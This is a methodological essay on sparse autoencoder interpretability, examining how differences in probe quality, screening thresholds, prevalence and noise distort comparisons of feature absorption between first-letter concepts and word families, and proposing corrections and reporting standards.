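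The advantage is one standard deviation on both concepts, but it raises AUROC by 0.16 on the hard concept and by only 0.002 on the easy one. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, an AUROC of 0.998 has a standard error of about 0.003 under Hanley and McNeil's formula, so sampling error could easily hide the gap on the easy concept.

For each of ten concept families, Dalili and Mahdavi selected latents that detect the family and tested whether a linear classifier could use them to tell which member was present, such as which weekday. With up to six decoder directions per family, accuracy was 86.2% for their grouped latents and 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best ordinary SAE. With up to 24, those figures rose to 94.8% and 86.7%.

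The advantage of grouped latents fell from 17.3 to 8.1 percentage points. But the odds of a correct answer were 2.8 times as high with grouped latents in both cases (6.2 to 1 against 2.2 to 1, then 18.2 to 1 against 6.5 to 1). Whether the advantage halved or stayed the same therefore depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by odds, and there is no particular reason to prefer accuracy.

Very hard tasks hide differences between SAEs too, because all SAEs will score close to chance if the activations barely contain the concept. Two SAEs can therefore look equal on the easiest and hardest concepts and very different on those in between, and someone could mistake this pattern for a discovery about the concepts.

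### One threshold can keep different concepts

A uniform screening threshold can still lead to unfair comparisons, because probes for the same concept may pass at one layer and fail at another. Suppose a study covers ten concepts at two layers, and at both layers the absorption rate is 10% for the same five concepts and 40% for the other five. All ten probes pass at the first layer, so the average rate there is 25%. At the second layer, only the probes for the five concepts with the lower rate pass, so the average is 10%. Absorption appears to fall by 15 percentage points between the layers, although it hasn't changed for any concept.

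If the threshold had removed the concepts with little absorption instead, the average would have risen to 40%. Screening may often keep the concepts on which SAEs do best, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

The same thing can happen when the filter applies to latents. In the experiment on predicting family members, Dalili and Mahdavi averaged only over families for which an SAE had a latent or group that detected the family well enough. In a smaller comparison, with 12,288 decoder directions and about 240 active latents per token, ten families passed this filter for most SAEs but seven did for BatchTopK. The averages were 68.0% for grouped latents, 65.8% for TopK (which keeps a fixed number of latents active per token), 46.1% for BatchTopK (which fixes only the average number) and 35.4% for Matryoshka SAEs.

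BatchTopK's average over all ten families would be 32.3% if it had scored 0% on the three it didn't detect, and 62.3% if it had scored 100% on them. Even the higher figure is below the averages for grouped latents and TopK, so BatchTopK ranks below both in either case. But the range includes the 35.4% for Matryoshka SAEs, so BatchTopK's reported lead over Matryoshka depends on the scores assumed for the three missing families.

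### Differences between letters

First letters are the most studied case, and absorption rates vary widely among them. Chanin and colleagues plotted the rate for each letter and found that different SAEs absorbed different letters. If all SAEs at one layer share the same probe for a letter, the quality of that probe can't explain why one SAE absorbs the letter and another doesn't. However, the plots combine layers 0 to 17, so changes in the probes from layer to layer may explain some of the variation.

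Chance probably also explains some of the variation between letters, especially for rare ones. If a probe detects 30 words and the true absorption rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 1,000 words, the standard error is 0.9 points. Even if an SAE absorbed every letter at the same rate, the measured rates for Q, X and Z would be noisier than the rate for S.

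The rarer the positives, the more F1 favors the high precision and low recall typical of sparse SAEs. This could help explain why Chanin and colleagues found a low best L0 for rare letters such as Z, even if SAEs don't need to be sparser to learn rare concepts.

To see this, suppose a latent in a sparse SAE fires on 50% of the words with its letter and 0.2% of other words, while a latent in a denser SAE fires on 90% and 2%. These rates are the same for both letters:

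| Share of words with the letter | F1 in the sparse SAE | F1 in the denser SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.5% | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The denser SAE scores higher for the common letter and lower for the rare one, even though each SAE treats both letters the same way. False alarms on 2% of other words have little effect when one word in ten is positive, but they far outnumber the positives when only one word in 200 is. The result for Z may therefore reflect its rarity rather than anything special about how SAEs represent it.

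Chanin and colleagues also compared letters using equal samples. For 100 words per original letter, they set that letter's latent to zero and raised another letter's latent, to test whether the model would answer with the new letter. Success still varied with both the original letter and the new one. Equal samples rule out some effects of rarity, but the researchers had used the probes to choose the latents, so a probe with a poor direction could have led them to a latent that would not change the answer.

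### From letters to concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the absorption test in a way that allows a direct comparison between spelling and meaning. They use ten families of 4 to 16 words each, with activations taken from places where those words occur naturally in a large text corpus. For each family, a linear probe separates the members from background tokens. The scores below are for GPT-2 with about 120 active latents per token. They include partial absorption, as the revised score of Karvonen and colleagues does, and the ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

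| SAE | First letters | Concept families |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% ± 3.0 | 52.7% ± 18.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 55.2% ± 1.4 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% ± 3.5 | 46.4% ± 3.6 |
| Grouped latents | 11.3% ± 0.9 | 23.9% ± 4.4 |

All four averages are higher for families. SAEs might absorb concepts of meaning more than concepts of spelling, but the scoring rule may also treat the two unequally. It counts an absorbing latent only if its decoder has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, and the absorbing latents must together supply at least 40% of the probe direction in the activation. In the original study on Gemma-2-2B, most latents that absorbed a letter had a cosine of only about 0.05 to 0.15. If the same is true of GPT-2, the rule excludes some latents that absorb letters.

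A latent for a family member should pass much more easily. If "Monday" combines a direction shared by all weekdays with an equally strong direction of its own, at right angles to the first, a latent for "Monday" has a cosine of 0.71 with the weekday direction. The probes' tasks also differ, since background tokens may be easier negatives than words with other first letters. Separating these explanations would require each probe's score alongside the absorption rate for its family.

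Comparing SAEs within one column is safer, because the probes depend on GPT-2 rather than on the SAE, so the same concepts should pass the filter for every SAE. Matryoshka SAEs did worst on letters but had the best (lowest) average of the ordinary SAEs on families, and unequal filtering is unlikely to have caused this reversal. Their lead over BatchTopK on families is large compared with the variation between seeds, but their lead over TopK is not. With half as many decoder directions, Matryoshka SAEs scored 51.0% on families, between TopK and BatchTopK.

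Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in the benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues, so even the result on letters doesn't establish how they compare with other SAEs. The two studies used different models and training settings, and either difference could have changed the ranking even if the concepts were the same.

For grouped latents, moving from letters to families also changes the unit being scored. Dalili and Mahdavi scored each direction in a group separately for letters but scored the whole group of six together for families. When they reduced the groups to two directions each, absorption rose from 11.3% to 13.9% for letters and from 23.9% to 43.4% for families, close to the 46.4% of the Matryoshka SAEs. Most of the advantage on families thus seems to depend on group size, which is a reasonable argument for large groups. But the rise from 11.3% for letters to 23.9% for families can't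 be attributed to the concepts alone, because the unit changed too.

Comparing latents directly with the labels, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids probes but doesn't solve the problem of difficulty. If an SAE scores badly on a species, its latents may not capture the concept, or the embedding it was trained on may not contain the concept in a linearly readable form. A probe on the embedding would help distinguish these explanations.

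The theory behind that study predicts that SAEs learn the most common features first. But F1 tends to be lower for rare categories even when the error rates are the same, so a low F1 for rare species would be weak evidence for the theory. Peng and colleagues have better evidence from comparing decoder directions between SAEs, which doesn't involve F1. In those comparisons, more common features were more likely to have matches.

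### A prediction that family size contaminated

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which concept families an SAE would absorb. They took the families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Each family is a general noun and its children, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear".

"Absorption" has a different meaning in their theory. When latent 1085 absorbed "starts with S", a latent for a specific word took over the direction of a general concept. Here, a single latent for the general concept replaces the latents for its children. The theory assumes that the direction of child i is

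u_i = v + α r_i

where v is the direction shared by the family, r_i is the direction specific to the child and α is the strength of the specific part. The directions v and r_i all have length one and are at right angles to one another.

Suppose k children are active together, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the children reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of λk. A single latent for the family costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, because it misses everything specific to the children. The family latent is therefore at least as cheap when

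λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, this threshold is 1.0 for two active children and 0.67 for four. Families with a lower threshold should be easier to absorb, so the threshold and the amount of absorption should correlate negatively across families. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower as the criterion for a successful prediction.

They tested 50 families on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, and the correlation was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.13 to +0.62. The result was not merely weak but in the wrong direction. A poor estimate of v could have been to blame, because α measures how far the children scatter around it. They therefore estimated v in three ways:

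| Estimate of the family direction | Correlation (prediction: −0.6 or lower) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | +0.41 |
| Average of the examples | +0.10 |
| Logistic probe | +0.46 |

None of the estimates supported the prediction, and the probe gave the most positive correlation. The main problem was the measure of absorption, which a better direction could not have fixed. Zhang and colleagues recorded the latent that fired most strongly on each example of a child, and their measure was the share of examples on which this was the family's most common top latent. Even without absorption, that share depends on the size of the family. If every child has its own latent and equally many examples, the share in a family of K children is 1/K, which is 25% for four children and 10% for ten.

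Family size also affected the predicted threshold, because Zhang and colleagues didn't know how many children were active together (k) and used the family size (K) instead. The threshold's factor of K/(K − 1) is 1.33 for a family of four and 1.11 for a family of ten, so small families tend to have a high threshold. They also tend to have a high absorption score, which produces a positive correlation between the two even when no family is absorbed. The absorption score had a correlation of −0.43 with K but only +0.10 with α². Once Zhang and colleagues subtracted 1/K from the score, all the correlations were close to zero.

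After the correction, the results no longer contradicted the prediction, but they didn't support it either. Family size may not be the whole explanation. In a replication on the larger Pythia-410M, the correlation was +0.49. Zhang and colleagues write that adjusting for K changed the correlations by at most 0.05, but also that it eliminated the misleading signal. These statements conflict, because a change of 0.05 would still leave a correlation of at least +0.44.

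They then developed a different measure on the same 50 families: how closely the family's direction matches the SAE's decoder directions, minus the average match for the children's directions. After adjusting for K, its correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They applied the same procedure, unchanged, to new families and found correlations of −0.61 and −0.91. Groups with randomly chosen children did not reproduce these values (p = 0.002). These results are much better evidence than correlations from only the families used to develop the measure.

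Even so, differences in how hard the family directions are to estimate could produce some of the correlation. At layer 6, the new measure estimates a family's direction by averaging over its children. If the theory's assumptions hold, the cosine between this average and the true direction v is

1 / √(1 + α²/K)

For six children, this is 0.93 for the compact family (α = 1) but 0.63 for the scattered one (α = 3). Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for each family and each child, and that each match is the highest cosine with any decoder direction. The measure is then 0.93 − 1 = −0.07 for the compact family and 0.63 − 1 = −0.37 for the scattered one. The scattered family also has the higher threshold, because α² appears in both formulas. Attenuation alone would therefore produce the predicted negative correlation, even with a perfect SAE.

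Random groups of children also differ in scatter, so the comparison with them is a good argument against differences in scatter being the full explanation. But real families may differ more in scatter than random groups do, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the groups on word frequency, depth in the hierarchy or spelling similarity.

The stronger correlation at layer 11 is also not evidence that the hierarchy is clearer there, because the two layers use different estimates of the family direction and include different families. The estimate is the average at layer 6 and the first principal component at layer 11. The filter kept 75 of the 80 new families at layer 6 but only 41 at layer 11, so at least 34 of the families used for the layer 6 correlation (−0.61) were not included in the layer 11 correlation (−0.91).

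## How can concepts be compared fairly when their probes differ in quality?

Zhang and colleagues calculated their correlations at layers 6 and 11 on different sets of families, which could explain the difference between the layers. At least 36 of the new families passed the filter at both layers, and recalculating both correlations on these alone would rule out that explanation.

Researchers can use a common set like this whenever the same concepts appear in every condition, whether the conditions are layers, models or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the earlier example of ten concepts at two layers, the five concepts that passed at both layers had an absorption rate of 10% at each, so the false drop of 15 percentage points disappears. But the result applies only to concepts that are easy enough to pass in every condition. The set also shrinks as conditions are added. If each concept had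 an independent 80% chance of passing in each of five conditions, only about a third would pass in all five. Probe quality can also vary within the common set, since a concept's probes could have AUROCs of 0.99 at one layer and 0.86 at another and both pass a threshold of 0.85.

A common set can't help compare first letters with word families, because no concept belongs to both. The table below contains invented data for such a comparison. "Agreement" is the cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate halves of the data. The last column is the cosine similarity between the probe and the decoder direction of its best-matching SAE latent.

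| Concept (invented data) | Probe AUROC | Agreement between halves | Cosine with the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter S | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Letter B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Letter K | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Letter Z | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Weekdays | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Colours | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Animals | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Tools | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The average cosine is 0.61 for letters and 0.45 for families, but the letters also have better probes, so the difference may not show that the SAE represents letters better.

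### Thresholds, matching and regression

Raising the threshold barely changes this gap, which is 0.14 with a minimum AUROC of 0.85 and 0.11 with a minimum of 0.90 or 0.95. Above 0.95, no families are left. A researcher who reported all of these results could fairly claim that the gap doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. But a threshold removes the worst probes without making the rest equal. At 0.90, the letters still have an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.925 for the two remaining families.

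Matching means comparing only concepts whose probes have similar scores. K pairs with weekdays at a probe score of 0.95, and Z pairs with colours at 0.90. The averages are 0.52 for the two letters and 0.50 for the two families, so the gap shrinks to 0.02.

Matching concepts by AUROC uses only half of them, the hardest letters and the easiest families. Some of these letters probably scored low through bad luck on the test set, and some of the families scored high through good luck, so their AUROCs would tend to move apart on new test examples. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching on one set of examples and checking the match on another.

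Regression keeps all the concepts. It estimates how much the cosine rises with probe score, then subtracts the part of the gap that the difference in probe score would predict:

adjusted gap = raw gap − slope × difference in average probe score

The two tasks' average AUROCs differ by 0.078. Adjusting for this difference with a single slope fitted to both tasks (1.51) reduces the gap between the tasks to 0.04. But the letters alone give a slope of 2.65, which would turn the gap into −0.05, and the families alone give 1.05, which would reduce it only to 0.08. With four concepts per task, there is no good way to choose between these slopes.

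Noise in the AUROCs tends to flatten the estimated slope, so regression removes too little of the difference due to probe quality. Using d′, the separation between the two classes' scores in standard deviations, may be better than using AUROC.

Probes with equal AUROCs can have directions that are not equally good references, although matching and regression both assume they are. The probes for K and weekdays both have an AUROC of 0.95, but the agreement between halves is 0.70 for K and 0.30 for weekdays. This could happen if the model separates weekdays from other words more widely but the researcher has fewer examples of them.

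### Correcting for noisy directions

The agreement between halves allows a more direct correction for attenuation, the lowering of cosines by noise in the probe. If the errors of the two half-data probes are independent, the cosine between the probes, a, is approximately the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. A probe trained on all the data has less noise. If it is close to the average of the two halves, its cosine r with the true direction is

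r = √(2a / (1 + a))

The latent's corrected cosine is its observed cosine divided by r.

We can check the formula against the earlier example of a mean difference estimated from 100 positives and 100 negatives. Two probes trained on 50 of each would have a cosine of about 0.38, and the formula then gives 0.75, which matches the earlier value. For weekdays in the invented data, a is 0.30 and r is 0.68, so the corrected cosine is 0.54/0.68, or 0.79. The corrected averages are 0.66 for letters and 0.75 for families, which reverses the gap to −0.09.

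The three methods lead to different conclusions about the same eight concepts. With a threshold, the SAE represents letters clearly better than families. With matching, it represents both about equally well, and with the correction for attenuation, it represents families better. If the assumptions about errors hold, the correction is the most appropriate of the three here, because the outcome is a cosine and the correction measures noise in the direction. It wouldn't help with an absorption rate, where the probe also determines which examples count.

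Low agreement makes the correction unstable. For tools, changing the agreement from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the corrected cosine from 0.66 to 0.89. At 0.05, it would be 1.23, which is impossible for a cosine. Researchers should repeat the split many times and report the uncertainty in the corrected value. They might also drop concepts with very low agreement, but this reintroduces screening.

### When both halves make the same mistake

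Agreement between halves can't reveal an error that both halves share. In the earlier example, a second property tilted the mean difference from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), and with enough data both halves will yield the tilted direction. Their agreement will be close to 1, so the correction will have almost no effect, even though the tilted direction's cosine with the true one is only 0.93.

The error can be much larger in practice. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness agreed almost perfectly across task texts, but their average cosine across prompt pairs was only 0.37. Suppose a latent has an observed cosine of 0.45 with one of these directions. Correcting it with the agreement across task texts leaves it almost unchanged. If we treat what the prompt pairs share as the concept and use the agreement across them instead, the corrected cosine is 0.45/√0.37, or 0.74. The formula for doubling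 the data doesn't apply here because the observed direction comes from a single prompt pair. The choice of what to vary between probes therefore matters far more than the precision of the correction.

For comparing letters with families, agreement across prompts and text sources is a stricter test than agreement between random halves of the data, although all the sources could still share a cue.

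Low agreement in direction doesn't always mean that two probes disagree about the text. Suppose activations have two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the second number hardly varies. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of two probes is

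w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

This correlation stays the same under any invertible linear re-description of the activations, whereas the cosine can change.

The distinction is particularly important when comparing models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then, under certain conditions, the final hidden activations of one are an invertible linear map of the other's, plus a constant shift if the output layers have biases. A probe for one model then has a counterpart in the other that gives every input the same score, even though its weights may be completely different. Real models rarely behave identically, and the exact result covers only the final layer, but it is still a good reason to compare probes from different models by their scores on the same texts. The cosine between their weights may depend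 more on how each model happens to represent information than on what the probes detect.

### Floors and ceilings

Another way to make tasks comparable is to place each result on a scale from the chance score to the best score one could reasonably expect. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both reference points for SAE-like networks trained on DINOv3, an image model. These networks group their decoder directions into blocks, much as Dalili and Mahdavi group latents.

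Fel and colleagues trained linear probes on the original activations for classifying images, labelling the parts of a scene and estimating depth. For each probe direction, they found the best-aligned block and measured the cosine between the direction and its projection onto the space that the block spans. They report the median for each method alongside a floor from random directions and a ceiling from real activations. They don't rescale the results, but the natural formula would be

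scaled score = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A task with an observed cosine of 0.45, a floor of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.65 has a scaled score of 0.60. A second task with an observed cosine of 0.30, the same floor and a ceiling of 0.40 also scores 0.60, although its raw cosine is 0.15 lower.

The comparison needs a floor because searching a large dictionary finds some alignment by chance. In DINOv3's 768-dimensional activation space, the best cosine between an unrelated probe and 32,768 random decoder directions would be about 0.15. If the same number of directions were grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, the best cosine would be about 0.18, because a block can match any direction in the space it spans. Without a floor, larger blocks would look slightly better even if none of the networks had learned anything.

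The ceiling is harder to justify because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and a probe's weights aren't an activation. Some of those weights may only cancel noise. So how well a block captures real activations may not be the limit on how well it could capture a probe. A single ceiling for a whole task also doesn't correct for differences in noise between probes.

Ceilings based on accuracy have a similar problem. When Fel and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of their networks, these probes did better at classification than probes trained on the original activations, and came close on the other two tasks. Using the original probe as a ceiling would therefore have given classification scores above 100%. This can happen because the networks' outputs are non-linear functions of the activations, which can make some information easier for a linear probe to use.

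The tasks also differed in how much accuracy they lost when the activations were degraded. Fel and colleagues rounded the activations more and more coarsely and applied a probe trained on the originals. Classification and scene labelling lost little accuracy when the rounded activations preserved about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. If an SAE's reconstructions reduce accuracy more on depth than on classification, this alone is weak evidence that the SAE has missed depth-related concepts. A fairer test would compare the SAE's accuracy loss on each task with the loss from an equal amount of rounding.

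### Removing the effect of prevalence

When the score is a classifier's loss, a useful floor is the loss of a predictor that knows only how common the concept is. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* defines

R = 1 − L / L_π

where L is the loss of a probe on a single latent and L_π is the loss of a predictor that gives every example the same probability, the prevalence π. A score of 0 means no improvement over knowing the prevalence, and 1 means perfect prediction.

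At a prevalence of 50%, L_π is 0.693, so a loss of 0.05 gives an R of 0.93. At a prevalence of 1%, L_π is 0.056, so the same loss gives an R of 0.11. Comparing the raw losses would make the two probes look equally good.

On a collection of labelled scenes, the SAE in this study had an R of 0.441, compared with 0.259 for principal component analysis and 0.001 for k-means, which assigns each image patch to one of 16,384 clusters. Yet k-means had the highest precision on each feature's 16 top-scoring patches, at 0.795 compared with 0.748 for the SAE. K-means probably improved so little on the prevalence overall because each cluster covers only a small part of a class.

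R only partly removes the effect of prevalence. Under the usual normal approximation, a well-calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would have an R of 0.59 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.43 at 1%. Rare concepts would therefore still look harder than common ones, even if the model separated both equally well. Testing every concept at the same prevalence is simpler, where possible.

### Autoencoders with random parts

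Random directions are a suitable floor for a cosine, but a trained SAE also benefits from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained SAEs in which some weights stay at or near random values:

| Baseline | What stays random | What can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | The encoder |
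| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions | The decoder and the firing thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values | The encoder, and the decoder within that limit |

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. At layer 12 of Gemma, the best single latent in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE classified concepts with 72% accuracy. The best baseline, which had a frozen decoder, reached 69%.

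Korznikov and colleagues' sparse-probing tests don't support their conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across the three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE scored significantly higher than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons. In one of the 21, the baseline had failed completely, with an accuracy of exactly 50%. With only three random seeds per comparison, the other nine don't establish that the two perform equally.

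The frozen decoder is also a poor baseline for sparse probing, because its encoder can learn freely and sparse probing doesn't test the decoder. The frozen encoder is a better baseline. It reached 64% at layer 12, so random encoder directions achieved more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. That is a good reason to be suspicious of high sparse probing scores, but the trained SAE still did substantially better.

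Latents in the soft-frozen decoder can move far enough from their random starting directions to align strongly with a concept. A latent that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. Unrelated directions in Gemma typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline's good performance is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough.

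These baselines can help separate difficulty from what an SAE has learned. From layer 12 to layer 19 of Gemma, the accuracy of the trained BatchTopK SAE rose from 0.721 to 0.806, and the frozen encoder's accuracy rose by almost the same amount, from 0.638 to 0.722. Most of the trained SAE's improvement could therefore come from the concepts being easier to read at layer 19, rather than from better latents. The scores varied between seeds with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03, so a small difference between the two increases could easily be missed.

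To compare letters with families, researchers could subtract each concept's score in a frozen-encoder SAE from its score in the trained SAE. This doesn't require a probe on the original activations, but it assumes that equal improvements over the baseline mean the same thing for easy and hard concepts. That assumption fails when scores are close to the maximum.

### When difficulty is part of the effect

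The main objection to adjusting for probe score is that probe difficulty may be part of what researchers want to study. A rare concept nested inside a more general one may be hard to probe and prone to absorption for the same reason. Comparing only concepts with equal probe scores would then remove some of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

Suppose 8 of 10 families are nested, compared with 2 of 10 letters. Nested concepts have a probe AUROC of 0.85 and an absorption rate of 40%, while the others have an AUROC of 0.95 and a rate of 10%. The average absorption rate is then 34% for families and 16% for letters. Matching on AUROC removes this gap of 18 percentage points, but SAEs do absorb these families more often, because more of them are nested. The matched comparison tests only whether families have more absorption than letters that are equally hard to probe.

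Now suppose the true absorption rate is 10% for every concept, and the measured rate reaches 40% only where the probe is bad. The AUROCs and measured rates could be exactly the same as before, but in this case matching gives the right answer and the raw gap is misleading. No statistical analysis of these numbers alone can distinguish the two cases, so researchers need to know why the probes are bad.

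If a probe scores poorly because it had too few labelled examples, it is appropriate to adjust for that effect when comparing concepts. The SAE was trained without those labels, so their number can't affect which latents it learned. The same reasoning applies if the labels were wrong or the probe's regularisation penalty was badly chosen.

If a probe scores low because the model represents the concept weakly, that weakness may also affect the SAE. The type of concept can then affect absorption through how strongly the model represents it. Adjusting for the strength of representation is wrong when estimating how much absorption differs overall, but reasonable when asking whether a difference remains among equally readable concepts. Even then, the answer can be biased if something else affects both readability and absorption.

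Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, describe a case where the low score comes from the model's activations. They used a driving simulator to create images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. Linear probes on the models' activations got worse quickly as the object moved further away. Because the concept stayed the same and the simulator supplied exact labels, the activations probably contained less linearly readable information about distant objects. Treating this decline as a fault in the probes would hide a real limitation of the models.

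A probe's score usually reflects both kinds of cause, so matching concepts by score can make a comparison less fair. If 10% of the labels for a family are wrong and the classes are balanced, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 will have a measured AUROC of 0.86. Matching would pair this family with a letter whose true AUROC is 0.86. The two concepts would look equally difficult, although the model represents the family much more clearly.

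Experiments can separate these causes better than adjustment. In the example with two possible explanations, researchers could collect more examples for the low-scoring concepts and retrain their probes. If absorption falls towards 10% as the probes improve, the bad probes probably caused the gap. If it stays near 40%, nesting is a more likely explanation. Researchers could also train the letter probes on as few examples as the family probes have. This makes the letter probes worse without changing the language model or the SAE, so any rise in measured absorption must come from the probes.

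Neither experiment helps if more data can't improve the probe. This can happen when the labels don't match the variable the model represents, as with white and black stones in Othello. In that case, researchers should report both the raw and adjusted gaps and explain what each one measures.

### Figures that readers need

A few additional figures would let readers judge most comparisons of this kind:

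| Figure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Held-out probe score for every concept in every condition, with its confidence interval | An average can hide large differences in difficulty |
| Numbers of positive examples used for training and testing | A shortage of labels can cause a low score even if the model represents the concept well |
| Number of concepts before and after screening, and how many pass in every condition | Averages may cover different concepts |
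| Results for the common set and at several thresholds | The conclusion may depend on which concepts pass |
| Agreement between probes trained on separate halves of the data | Noise in the probe's direction lowers its cosine with every latent, unless the latent shares the error |
| Agreement between probes trained on different prompts or datasets, in both direction and scores | Random halves share the same cues, and probes with different directions can make the same predictions |
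| Scores for random directions and for an SAE with a frozen encoder | A large dictionary matches some concepts by chance, and some concepts are easier to match than others |
| Raw gap and adjusted gap, each with its uncertainty | The adjustment may remove part of the effect, and its size depends on the method |
| Results after giving both tasks the same number of training examples | This tests whether a shortage of labels caused the gap without adjusting for how well the model represents each concept |
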